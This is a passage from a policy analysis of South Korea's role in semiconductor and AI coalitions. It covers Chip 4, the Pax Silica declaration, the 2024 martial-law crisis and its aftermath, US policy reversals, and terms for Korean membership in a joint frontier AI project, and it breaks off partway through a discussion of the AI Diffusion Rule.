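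*Fab 4 hold video meeting* (2023), a trade-press report, describes the February meeting in more detail. The four governments did not invite companies and kept export controls off the agenda. They discussed an early-warning system for shortages, in which Taiwan and South Korea would share information about manufacturing and Japan would share information about materials. Such a system would be useful but would not require South Korea to stop selling anything to China.

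In October 2022, between the two meetings, Washington introduced sweeping controls on chip technology exports to China. It acted unilaterally, so Chip 4 had no part in the measure that affected Korean fabs most. No binding agreement or joint export rule from the group appears to have become public since, though its officials may still exchange information privately.

### Why Seoul hesitated

Ministers openly acknowledged the danger of Chinese retaliation. Fear of retaliation explains why they avoided the word "alliance" and why Park talked about a bridge. It explains the decision to attend less well, because Seoul announced that decision before Park had seen Wang. Some people in Seoul also thought the danger was small. *Why Beijing won't retaliate against Seoul for 'Chip 4'* (Kim, 2022) described the government's efforts to present the group as only a partnership for resilient supply. China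 did not afterwards begin an open campaign against Korean companies like the one over THAAD.

Hu (2024), in *Cross-Strait Tensions*, sees more damage. Hu, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that South Korea's chip exports to China fell for 15 months in a row after the August announcement. But the world memory market was in a deep slump, and South Korea's chip exports to all countries fell over the same period. They recovered in November 2023, although Seoul had not left the group. Showing retaliation would require evidence that Chinese customers cut their Korean orders by more than other customers did.

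Seoul may instead have been holding out for exemptions from American rules. It had reason to, because Congress had just passed the CHIPS Act, which limits how much subsidised companies can expand in China. Samsung and SK hynix did receive a one-year exemption from the October controls, but South Korea had already attended the September meeting by then, so it had given up any leverage it had from staying away. TSMC also received an exemption for its Nanjing plant, although Taiwan had welcomed the talks from the start. Washington may still have rewarded South Korea for attending. Negotiating records that tied attendance to a particular exemption would strengthen this explanation considerably.

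The minister did mention one hoped-for benefit, better relations with Japan over its 2019 curbs on chip materials. Japan lifted the curbs a month after the video meeting, but Seoul's offer on compensation for wartime labour explains the timing better.

Doubt about the group's purpose has more support. BW Businessworld reported in August 2022 that Park said South Korea was expected to attend but gave no details of what the four governments would discuss. Taiwan's participation was another difficulty, since China does not recognise Taiwan as a country. Bae and Jo thought this participation was a likely reason for Seoul's delay.

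Korean companies also had reason to worry about sharing data. An early-warning system works only if members report problems before their customers notice, and Samsung competes with TSMC in contract manufacturing and with Micron in memory. When the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for information about their inventories and customers in 2021, Samsung and SK Hynix left out customer details. Korean officials do not seem to have cited data sharing as a reason for hesitating over Chip 4. If minutes of the September meeting showed Korean delegates objecting to data exchange or to Taiwan's status, that would suggest Seoul hesitated more because of doubts about the group than fear of China.

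On present evidence, Seoul's fear of retaliation and its doubt about what Chip 4 would be were largely the same worry. The industry minister said the risk of retaliation would depend on what form Chip 4 took, which nobody in Seoul knew in August 2022. Bargaining is the least supported explanation for Seoul's hesitation. Hu suggests that South Korea also wanted to win the orders TSMC would lose in a crisis over Taiwan. TSMC had 61.7% of the contract-manufacturing market in early 2024 and Samsung 11%, so Samsung would have welcomed those orders. But American chip designers could give Samsung orders without Chip 4, and rivalry with Taiwan should have made Seoul decide faster, since Taiwan had already agreed to join.

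### What the Pax Silica declaration requires

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration*. Taiwan attended only as a guest. Second Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina signed South Korea up and offered its companies' strengths in semiconductors, batteries and energy.

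The declaration extends well beyond chips, from minerals and energy to frontier models, but the signatories mostly "encourage", "seek" and "intend". They promise no money, set no deadlines and include no penalty for a member that does nothing. Their firmest promise is to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. On protecting sensitive technology, they agree that it is important to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own.

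Two versions of the declaration have circulated. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the milder one in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The passages The Korea Times quotes from Seoul's release match this version, as does the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*. NE Global printed a harsher version in *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*.

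| Subject | NE Global's text | Tokyo's text |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "coercive" | "excessive" |
| Overcapacity | "state-backed" | No mention of the state |
| Who might gain control of sensitive technology | "countries or entities of concern" | Nobody specified |
| Unfair trade practices | Those of "third countries" | No countries mentioned |
| Information networks to build | "only trusted" ones | "trusted" ones |

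NE Global's text may be an American draft, since it also invokes President Trump's call for new economic alliances. If so, somebody removed almost every phrase that alluded to China before the governments signed. Either way, the text Seoul released does not name China or require South Korea to restrict Chinese companies.

Washington was also allowing some sales of its own AI chips to China. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state responsible for Pax Silica, defended the approval of some Nvidia exports in the same briefing in which he presented the initiative, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. That would have made it hard for him to demand that Seoul give up ordinary memory sales there.

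The benefits of membership are also modest so far. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that signatories will get help buying American AI products. But foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join the groups that sell complete AI systems under a related American export programme. Samsung and SK hynix can keep supplying memory to the American companies that take part. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers call Pax Silica a club whose members could use chokepoints in the chip supply chain against outsiders. Members would first have to agree on common restrictions, which the declaration does not contain.

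### The June 2026 summit

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories in December to 14 on the eve of its second summit. Ten more joined at the summit, according to IANS's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit* (2026). They were Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, the European Union, Kazakhstan and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador). ITIF counted one more signatory by August.

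Of the new members, Germany and the Netherlands matter most for chipmaking. Pax Silica now includes Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, the four supply-chain countries that Forethought wanted among the founders of its joint AGI project. The other new members make the group look less like a club of chip producers, and 25 members would find it harder to agree on anything expensive. The group's size also makes it harder for Beijing to single out South Korea.

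Kim Jina opened the session on semiconductor supply at the June summit and presented South Korea's plans for its chip industry. She asked members to create a "stable and predictable business environment", according to *Deputy foreign minister attends Pax Silica Summit* (Ahn, 2026). Korean companies had good reason to want one, since membership has not protected South Korea from its main ally's trade policy. Trump announced higher tariffs on Korean goods in January 2026, the month after South Korea signed the declaration, and Washington announced another duty in July.

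The summit produced a separate declaration on AI, which 35 countries signed. It favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration may influence how members regulate AI, but it does not oblige anyone to share chips. The National (2026) reported that Helberg also announced Pax Pass, a scheme for partners that ship valuable AI supply-chain products. South Korea ships many such products, so Pax Pass may eventually benefit it more than the declaration does.

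### Why Seoul signed on the first day

The Korean government has said little in public about why it signed Pax Silica so early, so its reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances. Seoul knew what it was joining, because it could read the declaration and check that China was not named. In 2022, by contrast, it had to accept an invitation to Chip 4, a group whose purpose the members would settle later. Smaller demands do not explain the early signing, since the preliminary Chip 4 meeting required only attendance.

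Pax Silica's membership was also easier for Seoul to defend. Taiwan did not sign, so Seoul avoided the diplomatic problem it had faced in 2022. Singapore, which also tries to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, did sign. Both differences support the view that doubts about Chip 4's purpose and members had caused much of the earlier delay.

Beijing had also suspended its rare-earth restrictions a month earlier as part of its truce with Washington, and punishing South Korea for a mild declaration would have put that truce at risk. The restrictions had singled out advanced memory, so Seoul had its own reason to look for other mineral suppliers.

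Refusing the United States, meanwhile, had become riskier. Washington was about to end the standing permission for Korean fabs in China, and Samsung and SK hynix still needed licences for 2026. Seoul also wanted to keep the lower tariffs it had just negotiated. It therefore had little reason to reject a declaration that had almost no downside.

A friendlier attitude to Washington explains much less. President Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party tends to favour more open ties with China (DW, 2026), while Yoon, who hesitated in 2022, prioritised closer relations with the United States and Japan. If the president's outlook had decided the matter, Yoon should have joined quickly and Lee should have delayed. Lee's better relations with Beijing may even have made it easier for him to sign, because he could soon reassure Xi Jinping in person.

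The circumstances do not show which change mattered most. Records of the negotiations over the text would help, especially if they showed that South Korea had insisted on removing references to "countries of concern". If South Korea signed without asking for changes, American pressure would be the better explanation.

### Seoul's dealings with Beijing in 2025 and 2026

Lee first met Xi at the Asia-Pacific summit that South Korea hosted in Gyeongju in autumn 2025. They met again in Beijing on 5 January 2026, 24 days after South Korea had signed the Pax Silica declaration. The trip was the first state visit to Beijing by a South Korean president in six years, and Lee brought about 200 business leaders. The two presidents agreed to cooperate more on critical minerals, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Xi Hosts South Korea's Lee as Carney Plans China Trip* (2026). South Korea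 was thus seeking minerals from China, although Pax Silica is meant to reduce dependence on China.

The two governments described the January talks differently. The South Korean presidential office's *Outcomes of Korea-China Summit* (2026) lists 14 memoranda, including agreements to hold regular meetings of commerce ministers and to cooperate on digital technology. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks With ROK President Lee Jae Myung* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation on AI and urges both countries to make "correct strategic choices". According to the same account, Lee promised to respect China's "core interests and major concerns". The Korean summary mentions none of this. Beijing may have exaggerated Lee's assurances, or his office may have preferred not to publicise them in Washington.

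Lee and Xi held their third summit in Shenzhen on 18 November. Yi (2026), in *Lee asks Xi's 'constructive role' over Korean Peninsula issues*, reports that they concluded talks on services and investment under their free trade agreement, apart from some paperwork. Those talks had begun in 2018. Lee also noted that trade between the two countries had grown by nearly 50% in the first half of 2026. Soaring memory prices probably account for part of that growth, so the figure is weak evidence of how his policy has affected trade.

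Seoul has another reason to keep talking to Beijing, because it wants help with North Korea that a partnership on AI supply chains cannot provide. In November Lee again asked Xi to play a constructive role on the peninsula, and Xi supported dialogue between Washington and Pyongyang. RSIS (2026) argues that Lee wants a say in Korean affairs whatever the Trump administration decides about the North's nuclear weapons, while Beijing wants to keep South Korea out of an American and Japanese effort to contain China.

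Allies could reasonably call this balancing, but the meetings alone do not breach anything South Korea has signed. Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen the day after Lee did. The investment agreement deserves closer attention because it could make it easier for Chinese companies to buy into Korean ones. Korean law still lets the government block the transfer abroad of designated strategic technology, including advanced DRAM. Signing the Pax Silica declaration has not yet required South Korea to give anything up, as refusing a lucrative Chinese offer for such technology would.

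## The martial-law crisis and political reliability

President Yoon Suk-yeol's martial law lasted about six hours in December 2024, but South Korea then went almost six months without an elected president in charge. Memory production and exports continued throughout. The crisis delayed some laws and meetings but did not change what Korean companies supply to allies or withhold from China. The US government has changed the rules for Korean chipmakers more often than the South Korean government has.

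### Crisis, election and policy change

People who call South Korea politically volatile may mean a breakdown of constitutional order, a change of government or a change of policy. A breakdown occurs when officials ignore the rules about who may use power, for example by sending soldiers to stop a parliament from meeting. It can disrupt factories through strikes or unrest and leave allies with nobody authorized to sign an agreement. An election may replace the whole government without changing any of the country's commitments.

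A change of policy towards the coalition directly alters what a member delivers. Seoul might stop sharing information on memory supplies or let a Chinese company buy protected technology. A government can do either without an election or a crisis. A critic who argues that martial law made South Korea a worse partner would need to link it to such a change, or to a delay long enough to have the same effect.

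### From martial law to the trials

Yoon, a conservative, faced a National Assembly controlled by the liberal Democratic Party, which had cut his budget and impeached several officials. On the night of 3 December 2024 he accused the opposition of anti-state activity and declared martial law on television. A military decree banned political activity and put the press under army control, and soldiers and police surrounded the Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand it, and the cabinet complied before dawn.

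The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended his powers. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president, but the Assembly impeached him on 27 December, mainly for refusing to fill vacant seats on the Constitutional Court. Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok then led the country until the court reinstated Han in March 2025. On 4 April the court unanimously removed Yoon from office. Han resigned on 1 May to run for president, Choi resigned the same night, and Education Minister Lee Ju-ho took over. Voters elected Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party on 3 June, which brought the fifth change of executive power in less than six months.

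Yoon remains in detention. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial-law proclamation and using his security forces to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). He has also appealed against a life sentence for insurrection, while prosecutors want the death penalty. The Seoul High Court will rule on the appeal on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*).

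The most recent verdict, on 4 December 2026, concerned drones that Yoon sent over Pyongyang in about October 2024. Prosecutors said he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. The High Court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). In November the same court upheld a suspended sentence for false statements in his 2022 campaign. If that judgment becomes final, it will retroactively void his election, and his party will have to repay about 39.7 billion won in campaign expenses, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean ex-President Yoon faces possible election invalidation after suspended sentence upheld* (2026). Agreements his government signed with other countries should survive, because they bind the state rather than the president.

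### Fabs, exports and investment during the crisis

No Samsung or SK hynix fab appears to have stopped because of the crisis. South Korea exported $14.5 billion of chips in December 2024, 31.5% more than a year earlier. Chip exports fell 3% in February 2025, when ordinary memory was getting cheaper, but were growing again in March.

Investment also continued. Samsung and SK hynix finalised their American CHIPS Act awards within three weeks of the declaration. While Choi was acting president, SK hynix began building its first fab at Yongin in February and sent customers samples of 12-layer HBM4 in March. Companies plan such projects years ahead, so a few months of steady spending is weak evidence of how they would react to a longer crisis.

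Financial markets reacted faster, with the main Korean share index falling by almost 6% in four trading days and the won weakening. A weaker won raises the value of memory makers' dollar earnings in won, but also the cost of the foreign machines they buy.

### Delayed laws, tariff talks and meetings

The clearest effect on chip policy was to delay an increase in a tax credit. South Korea supports chipmakers mainly by letting them deduct part of their investment from their tax bills. Under President Moon Jae-in, large companies could deduct 6% of what they invested in new facilities. Yoon's government raised the credit to 8% and then, in March 2023, to 15%. In late 2024 both main parties supported raising it to 20%, but the Assembly left the increase out of the tax bills it passed a week after martial law. It approved the increase 79 days later, on 27 February 2025. On an investment of 10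 trillion won, the extra five percentage points are worth 500 billion won.

A broader chip support bill took much longer, but martial law explains only part of the delay. Yoon's party wanted to exempt research engineers from the 52-hour limit on the working week, and the Democratic Party and the unions objected. That dispute began before the crisis and continued after it. The Assembly passed the bill without the exemption in January 2026, almost eight months after Lee took office. The acting government had expanded its chip support package from 26 to 33 trillion won in April 2025, which required no new law.

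Tariff talks with Washington also started late. President Trump met Japan's prime minister in February 2025, 18 days after his inauguration, but did not meet a South Korean president until 25 August. Choi and the industry minister opened trade talks in Washington in April, and the two sides left the difficult decisions until after the Korean election. Even so, Seoul announced a deal on 30 July, eight days after Tokyo, and got the same 15% rate. South Korea pledged $350 billion of investment, equal to about 19% of its annual GDP, while Japan pledged $550 billion, equal to 14% of its GDP. The lost months may have weakened Seoul's position, but Lee had been in office for eight weeks when the deal was announced, and South Korea's dependence on exports and American protection could explain its proportionally larger pledge equally well.

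South Korea and the United States postponed a meeting on nuclear deterrence from early December to January, and the US defence secretary dropped a planned visit. The two countries held their large spring military exercise in March 2025 as usual. The day before Yoon declared martial law, Washington issued new controls on HBM tools and left South Korea off the list of exempt allies, so the crisis cannot have caused that omission.

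### Chip policy under Moon, Yoon, the acting presidents and Lee

| Government | Chip support | China and allies | US export controls | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 2017–2022 | 6% credit; law on strategic industries | Reassured Beijing over missile defence | Companies stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 | Chips become a security matter |
| Yoon, 2022–2024 | Credit raised to 15% | Moved closer to Washington and Tokyo; joined Chip 4 talks | Sought exemptions for fabs in China | Firmer towards Beijing |
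| Acting presidents, December 2024–June 2025 | Credit raised to 20%; larger package | No new direction | Companies obeyed the HBM ban | More money only |
| Lee, since June 2025 | Chip support act of 2026 | Signed Pax Silica; improved ties with Beijing | Companies accepted annual licences | Warmer towards Beijing |

Support for chipmakers grew under every government. Seoul's policy toward Beijing varied most, but those changes did not affect which chips Korean companies could sell in China, because American rules determined that.

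Allies had some reason to expect a larger shift in 2025. The first motion to impeach Yoon, in December 2024, accused him of antagonising China, Russia and North Korea and of following a foreign policy centred on Japan. The opposition removed this passage from the motion that passed. But as president, Lee visited Tokyo before Washington. Korea Economic Institute's *U.S.-South Korea Relations in 2026* describes his "pragmatic diplomacy" as an attempt to gain room for manoeuvre without leaving the American alliance.

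Liberal presidents before Lee had also maintained or deepened cooperation with the United States while in office. According to *After Impeachment*, an article in the *Asia-Pacific Journal*, Moon reversed his earlier position and allowed the THAAD deployment.

Technology cooperation has also continued under Lee. Yoon announced a "semiconductor alliance" with the Netherlands in December 2023, and in February 2026 the two countries' foreign and industry officials held their first joint dialogue on economic security and chips. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) also records a first meeting on AI with Japanese diplomats that month.

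The next presidential election could still bring a real change of policy. South Korean presidents serve a single five-year term, so Lee's ends in June 2030. Lee lost the 2022 election to Yoon by only 0.7 percentage points, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and another close election could produce a government with different views on China. A ten-year coalition project would have to work with at least two more Korean presidents.

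### The US Energy Department's sensitive-country list

The US Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, including nuclear weapons laboratories and the sites of the US government's fastest supercomputers. It keeps an internal list of countries whose nationals need additional checks before using its sites, information or technology. In early January 2025, about a month after martial law, the Biden administration added South Korea to the list's lowest category, "Other Designated Country". The listing took effect on 15 April.

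The department did not tell South Korea's intelligence service beforehand, according to The Korea Times' *‘Sensitive country’ label not shared with NIS* (2025). Seoul learned of the decision about two months late, and The Korea Times (2025) links the impeachment crisis to delays in talks about reversing the decision.

The official reason for the listing is laboratory security. South Korea's foreign minister told the Assembly that the department had connected it to a technology security review (The Korea Times' *DOE's 'sensitive country' listing related to technology security review* (2025)). Joseph Yun, the senior American diplomat in Seoul, mentioned "some incidents" at laboratories that many South Koreans visited. KION, a Californian broadcaster, describes one possible example, in which a contractor tried to board a flight to South Korea with the Idaho laboratory's reactor-design software.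 Nobody has confirmed that this case led to the listing.

Concern about nuclear weapons is another plausible reason for the listing. Yoon suggested in 2023 that South Korea might build its own, and the same *Korea Times* report on the intelligence service cites internal American documents that show proliferation concerns. South Korea was also on the list in the 1980s and 1990s, when it aroused similar suspicions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Is the US Sensitive Country Activation a Warning*. The evidence that martial law was a cause is weaker and is mostly the timing. In the same month, the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule put South Korea among 18 allies that could buy American AI chips almost without limit, so the Biden administration had not lost confidence in it generally.

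The list slows visits and restricts some jobs, but it does not ban research cooperation (U.S. Department of Energy, *What is the DOE Sensitive and Other Designated Countries List?*). Fermilab's *Foreign National Access Program (FNAP) Office Review Timelines* (2026) sets a 60-day lead time for new visitors from listed countries, compared with one to five days for most others. Under the department's March 2026 rules, approval for nationals of listed countries lasts at most two years instead of four, and they need a waiver to directly supervise a contractor with a security clearance (U.S. Department of Energy, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, 2026). At Berkeley Lab, foreign employees must pass a new review every two years to keep their jobs.

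Those rules also offer a partial way around the list. If a country formally joins a research project under an intergovernmental agreement, its nationals don't need this review to receive information that the project produces and the partners have agreed to share. A coalition could write such an agreement for Korean memory engineers, though they would still need approval to enter a laboratory.

Seoul and Washington agreed in March 2025 to resolve the matter quickly, but South Korea was still on Fermilab's copy of the list in January 2026. The department does not publish the list, and no removal appears to have been made public by early December. Israel, another founding signatory of Pax Silica, is also on Fermilab's copy, so a listed country can still take part in American technology partnerships.

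### Whether a quick recovery makes South Korea reliable

In March 2025, Lee Jae-myung, then opposition leader, argued that declaring martial law without warning allies, along with loose talk of nuclear weapons, had created distrust in South Korea's system of government (Asia Economy). Lee had an interest in blaming Yoon, but American officials also said they had received no notice of the declaration.

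Defenders reply that South Korean institutions dealt with the crisis quickly and by legal means. Lawmakers ended martial law within hours, the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon after four months, and voters chose a successor two months later. The courts have convicted Yoon of serious crimes but have also ruled against prosecutors, as when the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal on a perjury charge on 26 November 2026 (Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026)). The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), issued with Seoul, praised South Korea's "democratic strength and resilience". Such diplomatic praise is weak evidence, but it does show that Washington was not treating the crisis as a reason to distance itself from Seoul.

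The recovery was less certain than its speed suggests. The Assembly needed 151 votes to end martial law and got 190, so the vote would have failed if the blockade had kept out 40 more members. The drone operation is more worrying for allies than the six hours of martial law. Yoon risked a military clash with North Korea that could have drawn in American troops, and one drone crashed and exposed classified information. The head of the military's counter-intelligence command was convicted with him, which matters because a coalition that stored parts of an AI model in South Korea would depend on the country's counter-intelligence.

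An earlier case suggests that an acting government can keep a promise under foreign pressure. The Assembly impeached President Park Geun-hye in December 2016 over corruption, and her prime minister took charge. The first THAAD launchers arrived the following March, while China was punishing Korean companies. Acting presidents seem to find it harder to make new promises, as the tariff talks of April 2025 showed. A coalition would therefore be most exposed to a Korean crisis when it needed a quick decision that no existing agreement covered.

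### Washington's reversals and the Georgia raid

The United States has had no recent gap in presidential authority like South Korea's, but it has repeatedly changed policies that affect Korean companies.

| US decision | Reversal | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: VEU status for Korean fabs in China, with no expiry date | September 2025: revocation | 23 months |
| January 2025: AI Diffusion Rule | May 2025: withdrawal announced | 4 months |
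| April 2025: licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, which contains HBM | Summer 2025: sales allowed again | About 3 months |
| November 2025: 15% tariff ceiling confirmed in the joint fact sheet | January 2026: Trump announces 25% | Just over 2 months |

The decisions on VEU status and the AI Diffusion Rule followed a change of government, but the other two reversals happened under the same president. The US government never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally repealed it only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A company that had planned around South Korea's place in the rule's top tier would have wasted its effort.

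Seoul was partly to blame for the January tariff threat, because the Assembly had been slow to approve the investment deal even though the president's party held a majority. But it kept to the agreement after the US Supreme Court struck down the 15% tariff in February, according to Bloomberg's *South Korea Says US Trade Deal Still Intact After Tariff Ruling* (2026). In September Trump announced about $200 billion of Korean investment in American energy projects, including $54 billion for a gas pipeline in Alaska (Law360's *Trump Says S. Korea Investing $54B In Alaska Gas Pipeline*). Fear of replacement tariffs probably helped keep South Korea in the deal.

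The immigration raid in Georgia disrupted Korean investment more directly. On 4 September 2025, ten days after Lee's first meeting with Trump, federal agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah and detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Korean. US officials said the workers had entered illegally, overstayed or broken the terms of their entry. Many were specialists who had come on short-term business visas or visa waivers to install equipment, and the United States had no visa for that work. Most of the South Koreans flew home a week later, and Hyundai's chief executive expected the raid to delay the plant by at least two to three months.

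Lee warned that Korean companies would hesitate to invest in the United States if they could not send technicians. The two governments then set up a working group, and Washington confirmed that holders of business visas could install and repair equipment. SK hynix's chip plant in Indiana and Samsung's in Texas will need experienced Korean engineers to install machines and raise yields. Immigration officers could still stop the work, even though American economic officials wanted Korean factories.

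Some analysts now see a case for Seoul to rely less on Washington. The Peninsula (2026), a publication of the Korea Economic Institute, argues that American trade policy and the war on Iran have made close alignment more burdensome and weakened confidence in US commitments. The institute receives South Korean government funding, so it is not a neutral observer. The publication's suggestions include joining regional trade agreements, arming Ukraine directly and pursuing separate diplomacy with Iran, none of which would reduce the supply of Korean memory chips to American companies.

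## Whether South Korea should be a member, and on what terms

A coalition has good reason to make South Korea a priority supplier and a partner in export controls. The case for sharing model secrets with it and giving it a vote is weaker, and depends more on how the coalition designs its project than on the Korean fabs in China. A supplier partnership would give a US-led project most of what it needs from South Korea. South Korea already buys accelerators commercially, so it would probably also want a guaranteed right to use the finished models.

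### The case for membership

The argument has four premises:

1. The coalition needs Korean HBM.
2. It cannot rely on buying that HBM on the market.
3. Membership would secure supply to allies and denial to China better than contracts do.
4. The coalition can contain the risks that come from China.

Park (2026), in *Why is Korea an indispensable ally of US?*, supports the claim that the coalition needs South Korea with a projection that Samsung and SK hynix will meet nearly 80% of Nvidia's demand for HBM. But a joint project would need much less HBM than Nvidia. Leicht estimates that a middle-power project would use about three million Blackwell-class accelerators over four years. At eight stacks of HBM each, that is six million stacks a year, which would cost $3.6 billion at an assumed $600 per stack. Micron's present share of the HBM market is worth about $14 billion a year, so about a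 quarter of its output could supply the whole project.

Micron's other customers would then turn to Korean suppliers, so a coalition that wants enough computing power for its members' whole economies still needs South Korea. A coalition without the United States also needs South Korea, because Washington could forbid Micron from supplying that coalition. The premise that a coalition needs South Korea is weakest for a single American-led training project.

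Large buyers have secured Korean memory without a treaty. OpenAI's Stargate letters of intent with Samsung and SK are one example, though they do not oblige OpenAI to buy. Belfield's partnership would also use the market, ordering the next generation of accelerators in advance because other customers would already have reserved the current one. That works if governments can plan about two years ahead, but not in an emergency, when a late buyer has to wait behind companies with long-term contracts. Korean membership would shorten that wait only if Nvidia or another chip designer took part.

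Contracts can cover deliveries, but they cannot commit a government to enforce export controls. In September 2024 the US official Alan Estevez said Korean HBM should go to the United States and its allies instead of China, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. He also urged Seoul to join controls on quantum computing and chipmaking tools. Three months later Washington imposed the HBM ban under US law. Critics of membership can therefore say that the coalition already keeps Korean HBM from China and need not offer Seoul membership in return. They can add that Washington itself now considers sales to China of accelerators containing HBM3E.

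American law can make companies comply, but it cannot make Korean officials look for smugglers or adopt matching controls on Korean toolmakers. Seoul's willingness to do so will matter most when there is a glut of memory chips. Membership would help only if it created binding duties, which Chip 4 and Pax Silica did not. *Invested Allies* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that many US–Korean initiatives faded after a few meetings. It predicts that links between companies will last longer, but also recommends binding trade agreements for sectors such as semiconductors.

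The claim that the risks from China can be contained faces the strongest counterevidence. In 2017 Beijing obtained statements from Seoul about South Korea's future military cooperation, and Korean fabs would still need Chinese minerals if Samsung and SK Hynix left China. But both companies make their HBM in South Korea, and a project can keep its model outside the country. How well the coalition can contain the risks depends on what South Korea receives as a member.

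### What each part of membership exposes

Membership combines four things that a coalition could grant separately.

| Part of membership | How China could threaten it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Priority supply of chips | Halt ordinary DRAM at Wuxi or withhold minerals | Stockpiles and spare capacity in Korea |
| Aligned export controls | Punish companies that comply, or offer large orders in a glut | Joint enforcement and shared losses |
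| Access to model secrets | Recruit or coerce people | Vetting, and keeping the weights elsewhere |
| A vote on decisions | Threaten the fabs before a vote | Rules that deny any one member a veto |

A production halt at Wuxi would reduce HBM supply only indirectly, and it would not expose a model's weights. The plant ships blank memory chips, and weights enter memory only when an operator loads them in a data centre.

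The people who know the secrets are a more likely source of leaks. Korean courts have convicted engineers who took memory technology to Chinese companies. Belfield notes that the most secure government sites may require citizenship and exclude people with close relatives in adversarial states. Korean engineers who have spent years in Xi'an or Wuxi would probably face close scrutiny. South Korea is also on the US Energy Department's sensitive-country list, which would slow their access to the department's laboratories. Even if South Korea were kept out of the model, its memory makers would still know some secrets, because they see their customers' accelerator designs years before release.

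A project can also keep fewer secrets. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", an international public-private laboratory that would release its base models openly. Nobody would need to steal the models' weights, but China could use them too. That design suits a coalition worried about dependence on American companies better than one trying to stay ahead of China.

If South Korea had a veto, China could hold up the whole coalition by threatening Samsung's memory chip plant in Xi'an. Forethought's rules would give South Korea no veto, so China would gain little by pressuring it alone.

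### Who has proposed what

Plans for joint frontier development differ most over how members would share models and decisions.

| Plan | South Korea's place | Access to models | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Named as an ally | Probably by tier, after the United States | Consultation |
| Forethought | Founding member | Holds part of the encrypted weights | Weighted vote |
| Leicht, full member | Invited to join later | Full | Vote |
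| Leicht, lower tier | Open to other countries that pay | Guaranteed, one rung down | No full vote |
| Oxford Martin | One of the "bridge powers" | Could depend on contribution | For the founders to settle |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint would let members contribute money, computing power, data or talent, and suggests CERN's proportional contributions as a model. Memory chips would be an obvious contribution from South Korea. One of the blueprint's authors works at KAIST, a Korean science university that has promoted the plan in South Korea. The blueprint assumes that members can keep buying American accelerators. Leicht proposes that members protect that access by threatening to withhold lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries join, memory chips. South Korea would then have to threaten to withhold HBM from the United States, its own protector,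 which helps explain why Leicht doubts it would reliably take part.

Policy institutes that work on the US alliance mostly propose looser arrangements. CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* proposes widening the alliance, with South Korea connecting American AI to factories, robots and defence industries. At a conference in Seoul in May 2026, the engineering professor Seokjun Kwon called for a joint Korean, American and Japanese research platform on energy-efficient AI computing, according to Asia Business Daily's *KCCI and Korea-America Association Discuss Korea-US-Japan Industrial Cooperation Plans*. Neither proposal requires South Korea to have access to a frontier model's weights.

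Some designs would include China, which would change South Korea's position. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a project open to many countries, with tighter criteria for the people who handle sensitive research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence together. Its executive council might later admit states with particular leverage over AI development. South Korea could earn a seat because its HBM gives it the power to slow AI down. Nicolas Miailhe, another author of the Oxford Martin blueprint, suggested in The Korea Times in February 2026 that South Korea lead middle powers in setting common AI standards, which would not require a shared model.

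### The AI Diffusion Rule as a precedent

In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could receive American AI technology (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). South Korea was in the top tier. Most other countries faced limits on the chips they could buy, and China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed shut out.

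Exporters could supply the top tier under a licence exception. The recipient had to be in a listed country, and so did its headquarters and those of its ultimate parent, according to eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. The exporter also had to certify that it met certain requirements. Three cases show how this worked:

- A Korean company's data centre in Seoul could qualify.
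- A Chinese company's data centre in Seoul could not, because of its parent.
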